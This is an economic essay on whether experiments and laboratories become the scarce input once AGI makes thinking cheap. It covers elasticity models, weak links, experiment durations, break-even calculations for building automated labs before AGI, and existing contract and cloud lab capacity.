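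The hundredfold increase in thinking is plausible. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, estimate that the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. At that rate, the same money buys 100 times as much after about three years and four months. They contrast this with the average industrial robot, which cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later. At that rate, the price of a robot halves every 13 years, so in the time that thinking becomes 100 times cheaper, robots become about 16% cheaper.

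The table measures an experiment's value in discoveries, but a laboratory's owner needs money, and each discovery may sell for less when there are more of them. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and buyers pay five times as much in total for 30 times as many discoveries. Experiments then earn 9% of 5, or 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 they earned before. With an elasticity of 0.5, experiments would earn nearly twice as much as before even if buyers spent no more in total. The elasticity therefore matters to an investor in laboratories, who should prefer a low one unless demand for discoveries grows very quickly.

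### When simulation replaces experiments

If the elasticity is infinite, a computer can do whatever the experiment does. The formula becomes Y = 0.5C + 0.5E, and one more experiment adds half a discovery no matter how much thinking is done. The price of an experiment would probably fall, because labs could run a simulation instead, and simulations get cheaper every year.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, writes many candidate algorithms, scores them automatically and develops new ones from the best. Google DeepMind says the agent has helped design Google's next generation of AI chips and improve the analysis of genetic data. It works where a program can calculate how good an answer is. In materials science, its highest-scoring candidates are only leads until somebody makes and measures them.

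In carbon capture, for example, researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech ran 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations and used them to train a model to search for porous materials that can pull carbon dioxide out of the air. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, recount that critics doubted whether the model's candidates would bind the gas properly. One critic wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. An experiment was still needed to establish whether the candidates bind the gas as predicted.

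Simulators will improve, and specialised predictors such as AlphaFold already make many experiments unnecessary. But Du argued at Latent Space that good simulators need years of measurements first. If so, a field's experiments might be most valuable while developers still need the results to train a simulator, and lose much of their value once it is accurate. A laboratory that sold its data to the simulator's developers would then be helping to reduce demand for its own experiments.

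### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal, although its other parts worked. Jones also points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

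Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a model of the whole economy, with an elasticity below 1 between tasks. Even if AI did some tasks without limit, total output would stay finite. When the elasticity is 0.5 and tasks that earn a share s of income become limitless, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Intellectual labour earns about a third of US income, so automating all of it perfectly would raise output by about 50%, which matches Jones's figure. Automating software alone would add only 2%, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar by the two economists. In the example of thinking and experiments, thinking starts with half the income, so output could at most double.

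In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, AI gradually takes over tasks in production and research, and output is 4% above its earlier path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between such forecasts and those of AI company leaders to the assumption about weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 even in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. A task stops being a weak link once it is automated, and companies that build robotic laboratories are trying to automate experiments.

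These figures for the economy don't carry over directly to science. Haircuts and restaurant meals are weak links for total output but not for superconductor research. The limit on a research project depends on how much of its cost goes on thinking. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking could multiply output by at most 5 in a field where thinking makes up 80% of the cost, and by at most 1.25 where it makes up 20%. In mathematics, nearly all the cost is thinking, so there is hardly any limit.

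The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity. If thinking makes up half the cost, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ceiling from 2 to 16, even though thinking and experiments are complements at both values. There seems to be no published estimate of this elasticity for scientific research. Kording and Marinescu, who model physical work and intelligence as complements, take their figure from studies of workers and machines in manufacturing.

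They do collect evidence that extra intelligence has brought diminishing returns. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year across many fields even as the number of researchers grows, and information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual economic growth at its height. This is consistent with an elasticity below 1, but it can't establish that research is short of experiments. Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, in which case adding laboratories would bring diminishing returns too.

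### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

He lists several reasons why more intelligence may not help much. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need one result before planning the next experiment. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so a superintelligence might not do much better without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, and nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws and people's habits also limit how quickly a discovery comes into use.

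Even so, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His evidence is that a small number of people make many of these discoveries, often with little money and sometimes years later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to think of using it to edit genes.

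CRISPR is a good example of progress limited by a shortage of thinking, but a selective one, because nobody keeps a comparable list of ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory. Amodei himself is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, since some experiments have a minimum duration and researchers have to repeat them.

His guess is closer to the economists' framework than it may look. If thinking makes up half the cost of research and unlimited thinking can achieve at most a tenfold gain, the elasticity is about 0.77, which is still below 1. So someone can expect AI to transform medicine within a decade and also expect experiments to be the limiting factor.

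A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, finds even this too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei agrees that intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around many of them. For example, researchers might develop a test on cells to replace experiments on live animals. The owner of an animal-research facility would then lose business even if total demand for experiments rose. "Laboratories" is too broad a category for the third premise, because AGI could raise the value of one kind of laboratory by making another obsolete.

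### Whether ideas or tests are scarce

Agrawal and colleagues split research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get overall productivity. Taken literally, this means that a tenfold improvement in design alone raises output tenfold, so the model doesn't appear to have a bottleneck.

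But in their model, productivity in design is the chance that a given test succeeds, which can't exceed 100%. If a laboratory can test 1,000 molecules a year and one in 50 works, it finds 20 a year. If AI improves the selection until one in five works, the laboratory finds 200, and each test is worth ten times as much as before. Once every molecule tested works, the only way to find more is to run more tests.

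Real hit rates suggest how near that limit might be. The MoLRSI agent's antibacterial compounds had a 15.9% hit rate, so perfect selection would raise it about sixfold. The possible gain would be much larger for a harder goal, such as finding a compound that is also safe and cheap to make.

Better selection can also reduce the demand for tests. A company that wants a single working molecule needs about 50 tests on average when one in 50 works, but only five when one in five does. Laboratories gain only if cheaper discoveries lead people to look for many more of them. That seems likely in medicine and materials, where people want a very large number of things, but it might not happen in a niche with a single customer.

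AlphaFold provides some early evidence about which effect is stronger. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. Easier prediction thus raised demand for work that complements it. The study doesn't show that experiments alone became scarcer, because interpreting predictions is thinking rather than experimental work.

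In July 2026, ten Google DeepMind researchers and engineers argued that validation is the new bottleneck in science, because agents now produce ideas cheaply while testing remains slow and expensive. In one of their examples, a team led by José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads, and had not published the answer. Within two days, Google's hypothesis agent, Co-Scientist, returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés could recognise the right one immediately only because his team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory would have had to test the explanations.

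The DeepMind researchers add that many scientists already struggle to get enough time at shared facilities, and that more hypotheses will make the queue longer. Even mathematics has a similar problem, although a computer can check a formal proof. Thang Luong, who leads a mathematics project at DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

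Google sells agents that generate hypotheses, so it benefits if people believe that ideas are now plentiful. But Periodic had early trouble making sense of its own data, which Fedus regards as an intelligence bottleneck, according to 机器之心. He also has a commercial interest in his view, since Periodic Neon interprets such data. Still, his account deserves some weight, because one would expect the owner of a laboratory to stress the shortage of experiments instead.

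The two accounts are compatible because scarcity depends on how much of each input a laboratory has. A scientist who consults Co-Scientist gets many ideas but can run no more experiments than before. Periodic, by contrast, built a fast laboratory and left a small staff to interpret the results. Suppose a laboratory makes 25 samples a day and a scientist needs three hours to interpret each one. The laboratory would need nine or ten scientists working eight-hour days to keep up. If a model cut the three hours to three minutes, one scientist could interpret 160 samples a day, and the furnaces would become the bottleneck.

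AI is also acquiring the skills that make up "thinking" at different rates. Agents are better at proposing experiments than at working out what a surprising result means, so a laboratory could have too many hypotheses but too little capacity to interpret results. Jones similarly warns that although computers invert matrices very quickly, people still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. On the narrow definition, AGI would remove most of these shortages, because it could interpret and choose as well as propose. The DeepMind researchers' claim would then be true of far more laboratories than it is now.

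### How long an experiment takes

Whether faster thinking speeds up a field depends heavily on how long its experiments take. Suppose researchers in every field now spend 30 days thinking between experiments, and AI cuts this to an hour. The durations in the table are illustrative, although Amodei gives similar ranges for biology.

| Experiment | Assumed duration | How much faster each round becomes |
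|---|---|---|
| Measuring a finished material sample | 10 minutes | About 620 times |
| Making and measuring a new material | 1 day | 30 times |
| Growing and testing cells | 2 weeks | 3.1 times |
| Testing a treatment in animals | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| Clinical trial in people | 3 years | 1.03 times |

When experiments take minutes, nearly all the delay comes from thinking, so AI greatly speeds up research and the laboratory soon has to handle far more requests. In a three-year clinical trial, doing the thinking instantly would save only about a month.

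Extra laboratories can't make a round any shorter either. A hundred of them can grow a hundred cell cultures at once, but a project that needs ten two-week rounds, each depending on the last, will still take at least 20 weeks. An instrument or method that halves the length of each round may therefore be more useful than having twice as many robots.

Intelligence can still help a slow field by improving what gets tested. If AI raised the success rate of clinical trials from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. Amodei also argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a trial of one drug needs 1,000 patients, a trial of a drug twice as effective would need about 250. The Covid vaccines, which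 worked very well, won approval in nine months. But testing whether a drug prevents a disease that takes ten years to develop would take longer than that, however well the drug worked.

The slowest experiments are thus the hardest for AGI to replace, but a robotic laboratory doesn't provide most of what they need. In a clinical trial, the scarce inputs are patients, doctors and regulators' approval, so a hospital network may gain more from cheap intelligence than Lila or Medra. Periodic and Radical AI own more of what their field requires, since furnaces and diffraction instruments are enough to test many materials. But their competitors can buy the same equipment, and will have more reason to as the price of an experiment rises.

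## Building laboratories before AGI arrives

Even if experiments become much more valuable after AGI, someone who built a laboratory in preparation could still lose money. The early builder has an advantage only until rivals' laboratories are running. The laboratory also has to last until AGI arrives and cover at least some of its costs in the meantime.

### A break-even example

In this invented example, which leaves out interest, a company spends $500 million on a laboratory that lasts five years and earns $60 million a year after running costs. Once AGI arrives, the laboratory earns $400 million a year until rivals have built their own, then $60 million a year again.

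Without AGI, the laboratory earns $300 million over its life, which is $200 million less than its $500 million cost. If AGI arrives in time and rivals need two years to catch up, the laboratory earns $400 million in each of those two years and $60 million in each of the other three. The total is $980 million, or $480 million more than the cost. If p is the probability of this outcome, the company breaks even on average when 480p = 200(1 − p), which makes p about 29%.

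Each year of scarcity adds $340 million, so the laboratory needs about seven months of it to recover the $200 million.

| Time rivals need | Result if AGI arrives in time | Chance of AGI needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Loses $30 million | None is high enough |
| 1 year | Gains $140 million | 59% |
| 2 years | Gains $480 million | 29% |
| 3 years | Gains $820 million | 20% |

If the laboratory takes two years to build, the company gets both years of high earnings only if AGI arrives between two and five years after construction starts. If AGI arrives after one year, rivals that start building that day will open only a year after the company does. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the seven years between the start of construction and the laboratory's closure, the company needs a 41% chance of AGI during those seven years to break even.

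A laboratory started in January 2027 would close in January 2034. If AGI arrived in October 2032, the date forecast on Metaculus, the laboratory would have about 15 months of high earnings and gain $225 million. If AGI arrived in 2050, the laboratory would have been closed for 16 years.

### How long rivals would need

Two automated biology laboratories that Ginkgo Bioworks is building at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Washington state, show how much construction times vary. Ginkgo's *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy* (2025), published on 30 July, announced a $4.66 million contract for the smaller one, AMP2, which studies microbes that can't survive in oxygen. SynBioBeta reports that AMP2 has 14 robots and 18 instruments, which Ginkgo installed as a modular unit at an existing research centre. It became operational in January 2026, according to PNNL (2026),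 about six months after the announcement.

The larger one, M2PC, needs a new 30,800-square-foot building. According to the timeline in EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, the Department of Energy approved the project in fiscal year 2024 and awarded contracts in November 2025. Construction began on 20 October 2026. The laboratory should open to users in fiscal year 2029, which starts in October 2028, so the project should take three to four years from contract to opening. Design and permits presumably took up much of the 11 months between the contracts and the groundbreaking.

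Other projects fall between these two. The drug company Eli Lilly unveiled a robotic laboratory in San Diego in January 2020. CPHI Online's *Lilly launches new robotic laboratory* reports that it was part of a $90 million investment Lilly made in 2017. Carnegie Mellon University put its $40 million Cloud Lab, which scientists operate over the internet, in a building it already owned. Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* reported in January 2023 that the lab would be fully operational by that autumn, but it opened in spring 2024.

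Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for a rival that has to fit out a large laboratory, but may be too short if it needs a new building. But AMP2 took six months, and at that speed the laboratory in the example loses money. A rival with enough suitable space could order 107 units at AMP2's price for $500 million. Nobody has tried to install that many at once, and if every company ordered them in the month AGI arrived, the makers would have long waiting lists. Space can also be hard to find. Emerald Cloud Lab blamed a lack of suitable facilities in the San Francisco Bay Area when it cut 30 jobs and moved some operations to Texas, according to *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

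After a laboratory is built, engineers also have to program its machines for each procedure. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, an essay based on conversations with more than a dozen people in the field, describes how an engineer programs a machine that moves liquids by specifying every transfer, adjusting the machine's speed and delays to suit each liquid, and entering the exact dimensions of each container. The essay estimates that this takes 40 hours for a moderately complex procedure. At that rate, 500 procedures would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten engineers.

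AGI could write the machines' instructions in minutes, though somebody would still have to test them with real liquids. An early builder's experience with its machines is therefore probably the advantage it would lose fastest to AGI. Trained staff may be harder to replace. Carnegie Mellon began training its faculty on Emerald's system in late 2019, more than four years before its own laboratory opened, and planned to have Emerald's technicians run the laboratory for the first few years.

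### Capacity that already exists

The owner of AGI may not have to wait for anyone to build a laboratory, because contract research firms already run experiments at large scale. 张 (2026) reports in *药明康德前三季度收入同比增长38.6%，再度上调全年收入指引至610-619亿元* that WuXi AppTec, the Chinese contractor whose American customers Warp Sciences hopes to win, made and delivered more than 450,000 new compounds in 12 months. That is more than 1,200 a day, compared with the 25 alloys a day that Radical AI reports, although alloys and drug molecules take different work.

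WuXi could also expand quickly. WuXi AppTec (2026) expects to invest 8.0–8.5 billion yuan this year, which is more than $1 billion and over twice the cost of the laboratory in the example, and it is starting work on a new site ahead of schedule. But its customers have already placed orders worth 76.7 billion yuan, more than it expects to earn in 2026, so a new customer in a hurry might have to outbid them. More than three-quarters of its revenue also comes from developing and manufacturing drugs, which doesn't help somebody who wants to test a new idea.

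US restrictions on Chinese contractors could keep much of this capacity away from American AI developers. WuXi AppTec (2026) calls its inclusion on the US defence department's list erroneous and is fighting it in court. If the restrictions hold, an early laboratory in the United States will face less competition, whatever happens with AGI. It would still face competition from GenScript (2026), a contractor founded in New Jersey that says its AI drug discovery business doubled in the first half of 2026.

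Cloud laboratories are closer to what an AI would need, because customers send instructions as code. In that sense they are already "configured for" AI, a phrase from the LessWrong post *AI Science Companies*. GPT-5 has directed experiments on Ginkgo's machines. Software access to laboratories is therefore unlikely to be scarce for long.

Cloud laboratories have done poorly as businesses. Transcriptic, founded in 2012, let customers run biology experiments through a website, and became Strateos after a merger. In April 2023, Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* reported that Strateos, which had more than 200 instruments, was turning to building laboratories on its customers' premises. The company folded the same year, according to *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*. Emerald has survived and has about 170 employees, but new customers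 have to contact the company before they can use its system.

The automation engineers interviewed for the essay don't think the technology came too early, since today's machines aren't very different. One investor's explanation is that these companies tried to offer every kind of experiment and made none of them easy. A Transcriptic customer had to buy an enzyme from one supplier, ship it to the laboratory and pay to have it moved into the right tubes. Finding errors from a distance was expensive because it was hard to tell the customer's mistakes from Transcriptic's. AGI could write better instructions and find the errors, but it wouldn't remove the need to ship the enzyme.

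### The Genesis Mission

The US government is trying to connect its laboratories through the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), gave the Department of Energy 240 days to review which of its facilities could run experiments directed by AI. M2PC is part of the programme. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) announced in August that it has Genesis funding to develop software that would let autonomous laboratories work as one network.

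Genesis had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The programme is creating less laboratory capacity than that number suggests. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists the largest recent awards, which average about $13 million. Most are for software, simulation or design, such as a computer model of a fusion device. One project, a plan to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size, may need many new measurements.

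The Genesis Mission is also short of money. Its director, Darío Gil, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that "we are limited by funding" and that upgrades to scientific instruments aren't finished. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, but in forms such as computing power and access to models, which don't give laboratories more furnaces or incubators.

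So Genesis is unlikely to build enough laboratories in the next few years to end a shortage. It could still reduce one by making existing public laboratories easier for AI to use. The government can also decide who uses them. AMP2 was reserved for Genesis projects through 2026, and other researchers have to compete for access from 2027, according to *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab* (Visick, 2025). A company that has just developed AGI might not be able to rent AMP2 at any price unless the government allowed it.

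The programme also gives some start-ups partners and money. Lila's *Powering American Science* says the company has won three early-stage Genesis awards, each with a national laboratory or a research university.

### Whether AGI would want today's laboratories

A laboratory designed in 2026 could be out of date when AGI arrives. AGI might design much better robots, but robots may be a small part of the laboratory's value. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* prices a common robot arm at $25,000 to $35,000. If each of M2PC's 97 robots cost $35,000, all of them would cost $3.4 million, about 7% of Ginkgo's $47 million contract. Replacing them all would be affordable, and the instruments would still work.

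Better intelligence could hurt the owner more by making cheap machines good enough. Zeon Systems, a start-up covered in the essay, is betting on this. A robot that can see and correct a loose pipette tip doesn't need such precise parts. An owner who had paid for precision would then compete with rivals who hadn't. Medra puts robot arms on standard instruments, which could have a similar effect by letting rivals automate ordinary laboratories without rebuilding them.

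AGI could also start by directing people instead of robots. If automating a procedure takes 40 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000. That is 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs, but $80 a run over 50, and a technician is often cheaper than that. Laboratories repeat most research procedures relatively few times because scientists keep changing them. AGI could send instructions to trained technicians worldwide on the day it arrived, so many conventional laboratories could become rivals to automated ones without any construction.

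Technicians work shifts, vary in how they carry out procedures and take years to train. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI assistance did little to help novices complete a whole virology procedure, so AGI would depend at first on existing technicians. AGI would also make robots more attractive for small jobs. If it cut the engineer's setup time for the 50-run procedure from 40 hours to one, setup would cost $2 a run instead of $80. A flexible robotic laboratory could then take on work that only people can do economically today.

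A more serious risk, at least in biology, is that the laboratory runs the wrong experiments. The essay describes a 2022 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues on how well laboratory tests predict whether a drug will help patients. Raising the correlation between test results and benefit to patients by 0.1, say from 0.5 to 0.6, can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk discovered a class of antibiotics by testing a few hundred dyes on infected mice. Seven decades later, the drug company GSK ran 67 campaigns, each testing up to 500,000 compounds on isolated bacterial proteins, and found no candidate worth taking into clinical trials.

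If AGI's first contribution were a better test, a laboratory built to run the old one millions of times would lose much of its value. A laboratory that could change its tests would keep more of it. A materials laboratory is probably less exposed to this risk than a drug laboratory, which has to predict from its tests what will happen in patients. A materials laboratory can often measure the property the customer wants directly, such as whether a sample has no electrical resistance at 34 kelvin.

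### Earning money before AGI

The company's ordinary earnings matter as much as the date of AGI. If the laboratory earned money only during the two years of scarcity, it would need a 62.5% chance of AGI to break even, compared with 29% in the original example. If it earned $100 million a year without AGI, it would recover its cost in five years.

Judging by existing laboratories, earning $60 million a year looks optimistic. Carnegie Mellon expected its $40 million laboratory to cost about $3.5 million a year to run. At the same ratio, a $500 million laboratory would cost about $44 million a year to run, so it would need about $104 million in revenue to earn $60 million after running costs. The average experiment at Emerald cost $25 in 2019 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). At that price, the $500 million laboratory would have to sell more than four million experiments a year.

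It could charge much more for larger jobs. Strateos said it charged from over $100,000 to over $500,000 to screen a library of molecules, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* But 208 screenings a year at $500,000 each would be a lot of business for a new laboratory. Ginkgo's company-wide annual revenue was $237 million in July 2025, and analysts still thought it was spending its cash quickly, according to *Ginkgo to deploy automation tech at PNNL lab in $4.66M deal* (2025).

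Some laboratory businesses do make good profits. WuXi's adjusted net profit margin was about 40% in the first nine months of 2026, though it earned this mostly from development and manufacturing. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* describes Plasmidsaurus, which built a dominant business sequencing plasmids, small rings of DNA. Customers post a tube and receive the results, and the company handles everything in between.

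The easiest way for a laboratory to earn money now seems to be doing one standard task very cheaply, but AGI would probably need a laboratory that could do many different things. A highly flexible laboratory might resemble Transcriptic and run out of money before AGI arrived. Periodic's choice of powder synthesis is a possible compromise, because the same equipment can make many kinds of solid for industrial customers.

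### Who would capture the gain

The example assumes that the laboratory's owner gets $400 million of the value AGI makes possible in a year. Suppose a year of experiments at the laboratory is worth $740 million when AGI directs them. Without a deal, the laboratory earns $60 million from other customers and AGI's owner gets nothing. Working together therefore creates an extra $680 million. If the two sides split that equally, the laboratory earns $60 million + $340 million = $400 million.

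But AGI's owner may be able to hire a contract firm instead. If that gave it $500 million of value, a deal with the laboratory would create only another $180 million. An equal split would leave the laboratory with $150 million a year. Over five years, including two with AGI, it would earn $480 million and lose $20 million overall. So the early laboratory can lose money because its customer has an alternative, even when AGI arrives in time and rivals need two years to build.

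The number of companies with AGI matters just as much. If five developers had AGI and there was only one suitable laboratory, they would bid against each other and the laboratory could charge nearly the full $740 million. If one developer had AGI and five laboratories were idle, it could pay a laboratory little more than the laboratory already earned. A developer with its own laboratory, as Google DeepMind plans to have, could more easily refuse a high price.

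Contracts also determine who owns the discoveries. Carnegie Mellon owns the building, the instruments and the resulting intellectual property, while Emerald holds the software licence that lets the instruments work together. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that teams in the Genesis Mission typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. Under either arrangement, anyone who supplied only laboratory time would receive a fee but no share of a valuable discovery.

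A cloud laboratory may not learn much from its customers' work. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case* presents this as an advantage, because customers make all the scientific decisions and keep the know-how in-house. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out that the provider doesn't necessarily know what experiments its customers are running. A laboratory that wants to collect valuable data therefore has to choose many of its own experiments or persuade customers to share their results. Periodic does the first, and pays for the experiments that fail.

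### Data, instruments or an option to build

Data can outlast the laboratory that produced them, and AGI could use them immediately. Their value depends partly on how long a rival would need to repeat the experiments. A laboratory that makes 25 alloys a day has about 45,000 results after five years. Ten laboratories of the same size could produce that many in six months. But if the first laboratory had spent those five years measuring how alloys corrode in seawater, rivals might need another five years to get the same data, however many laboratories they had. Somebody preparing for AGI should therefore start the slow experiments first, provided the results will be useful to AGI.

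When rivals rush to build laboratories, the laboratory's owner loses its high earnings, but instrument makers sell more diffraction machines and liquid handlers. Instrument makers also have customers whether or not AGI arrives. Robot arms may be their least profitable product, since factories and warehouses already buy similar ones from many suppliers and the hardware is becoming a commodity.

A company could also prepare to build a laboratory but wait for AGI before completing it. Suppose it spends $50 million on a site, permits, an empty building and a small pilot laboratory. If AGI arrives, it spends the other $450 million and opens in six months, while rivals need two years. It earns $400 million a year for the 18 months before rivals open, then $60 million a year for three and a half years. After subtracting the $500 million it spent, it gains $310 million. If AGI doesn't arrive, it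 loses only the $50 million.

This option breaks even at a 14% chance of AGI, about half the 29% needed to justify the full laboratory. Building the whole laboratory at once gives a better expected return than the option only if the chance of AGI arriving in time is above about 47%. The option also lets the company decide not to build if rivals turn out to have prepared in the same way. But the company would be ordering instruments at the same time as everybody else, so the six months could easily become a year or more.

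| What the company owns | Loss if AGI doesn't arrive | If rivals can build quickly | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full laboratory | $200 million in the example | High earnings end early | Customers use laboratories that already exist |
| Experimental data | The cost of experiments that customers didn't pay for | Rivals repeat the quick experiments but not the slow ones | AGI needs different data |
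| An instrument business | Perhaps none, if ordinary laboratories buy enough | Sales rise | Intelligent control makes cheaper machines good enough |
| An option to build | $50 million in the example | The company can decide not to build | Instruments are hard to get after AGI arrives |

Another advantage of small laboratories is that their owners learn from them what to build next. PNNL's AMP2 is a working prototype for M2PC. Its contract price was about a tenth of M2PC's, and it will have been running for nearly three years when M2PC opens.
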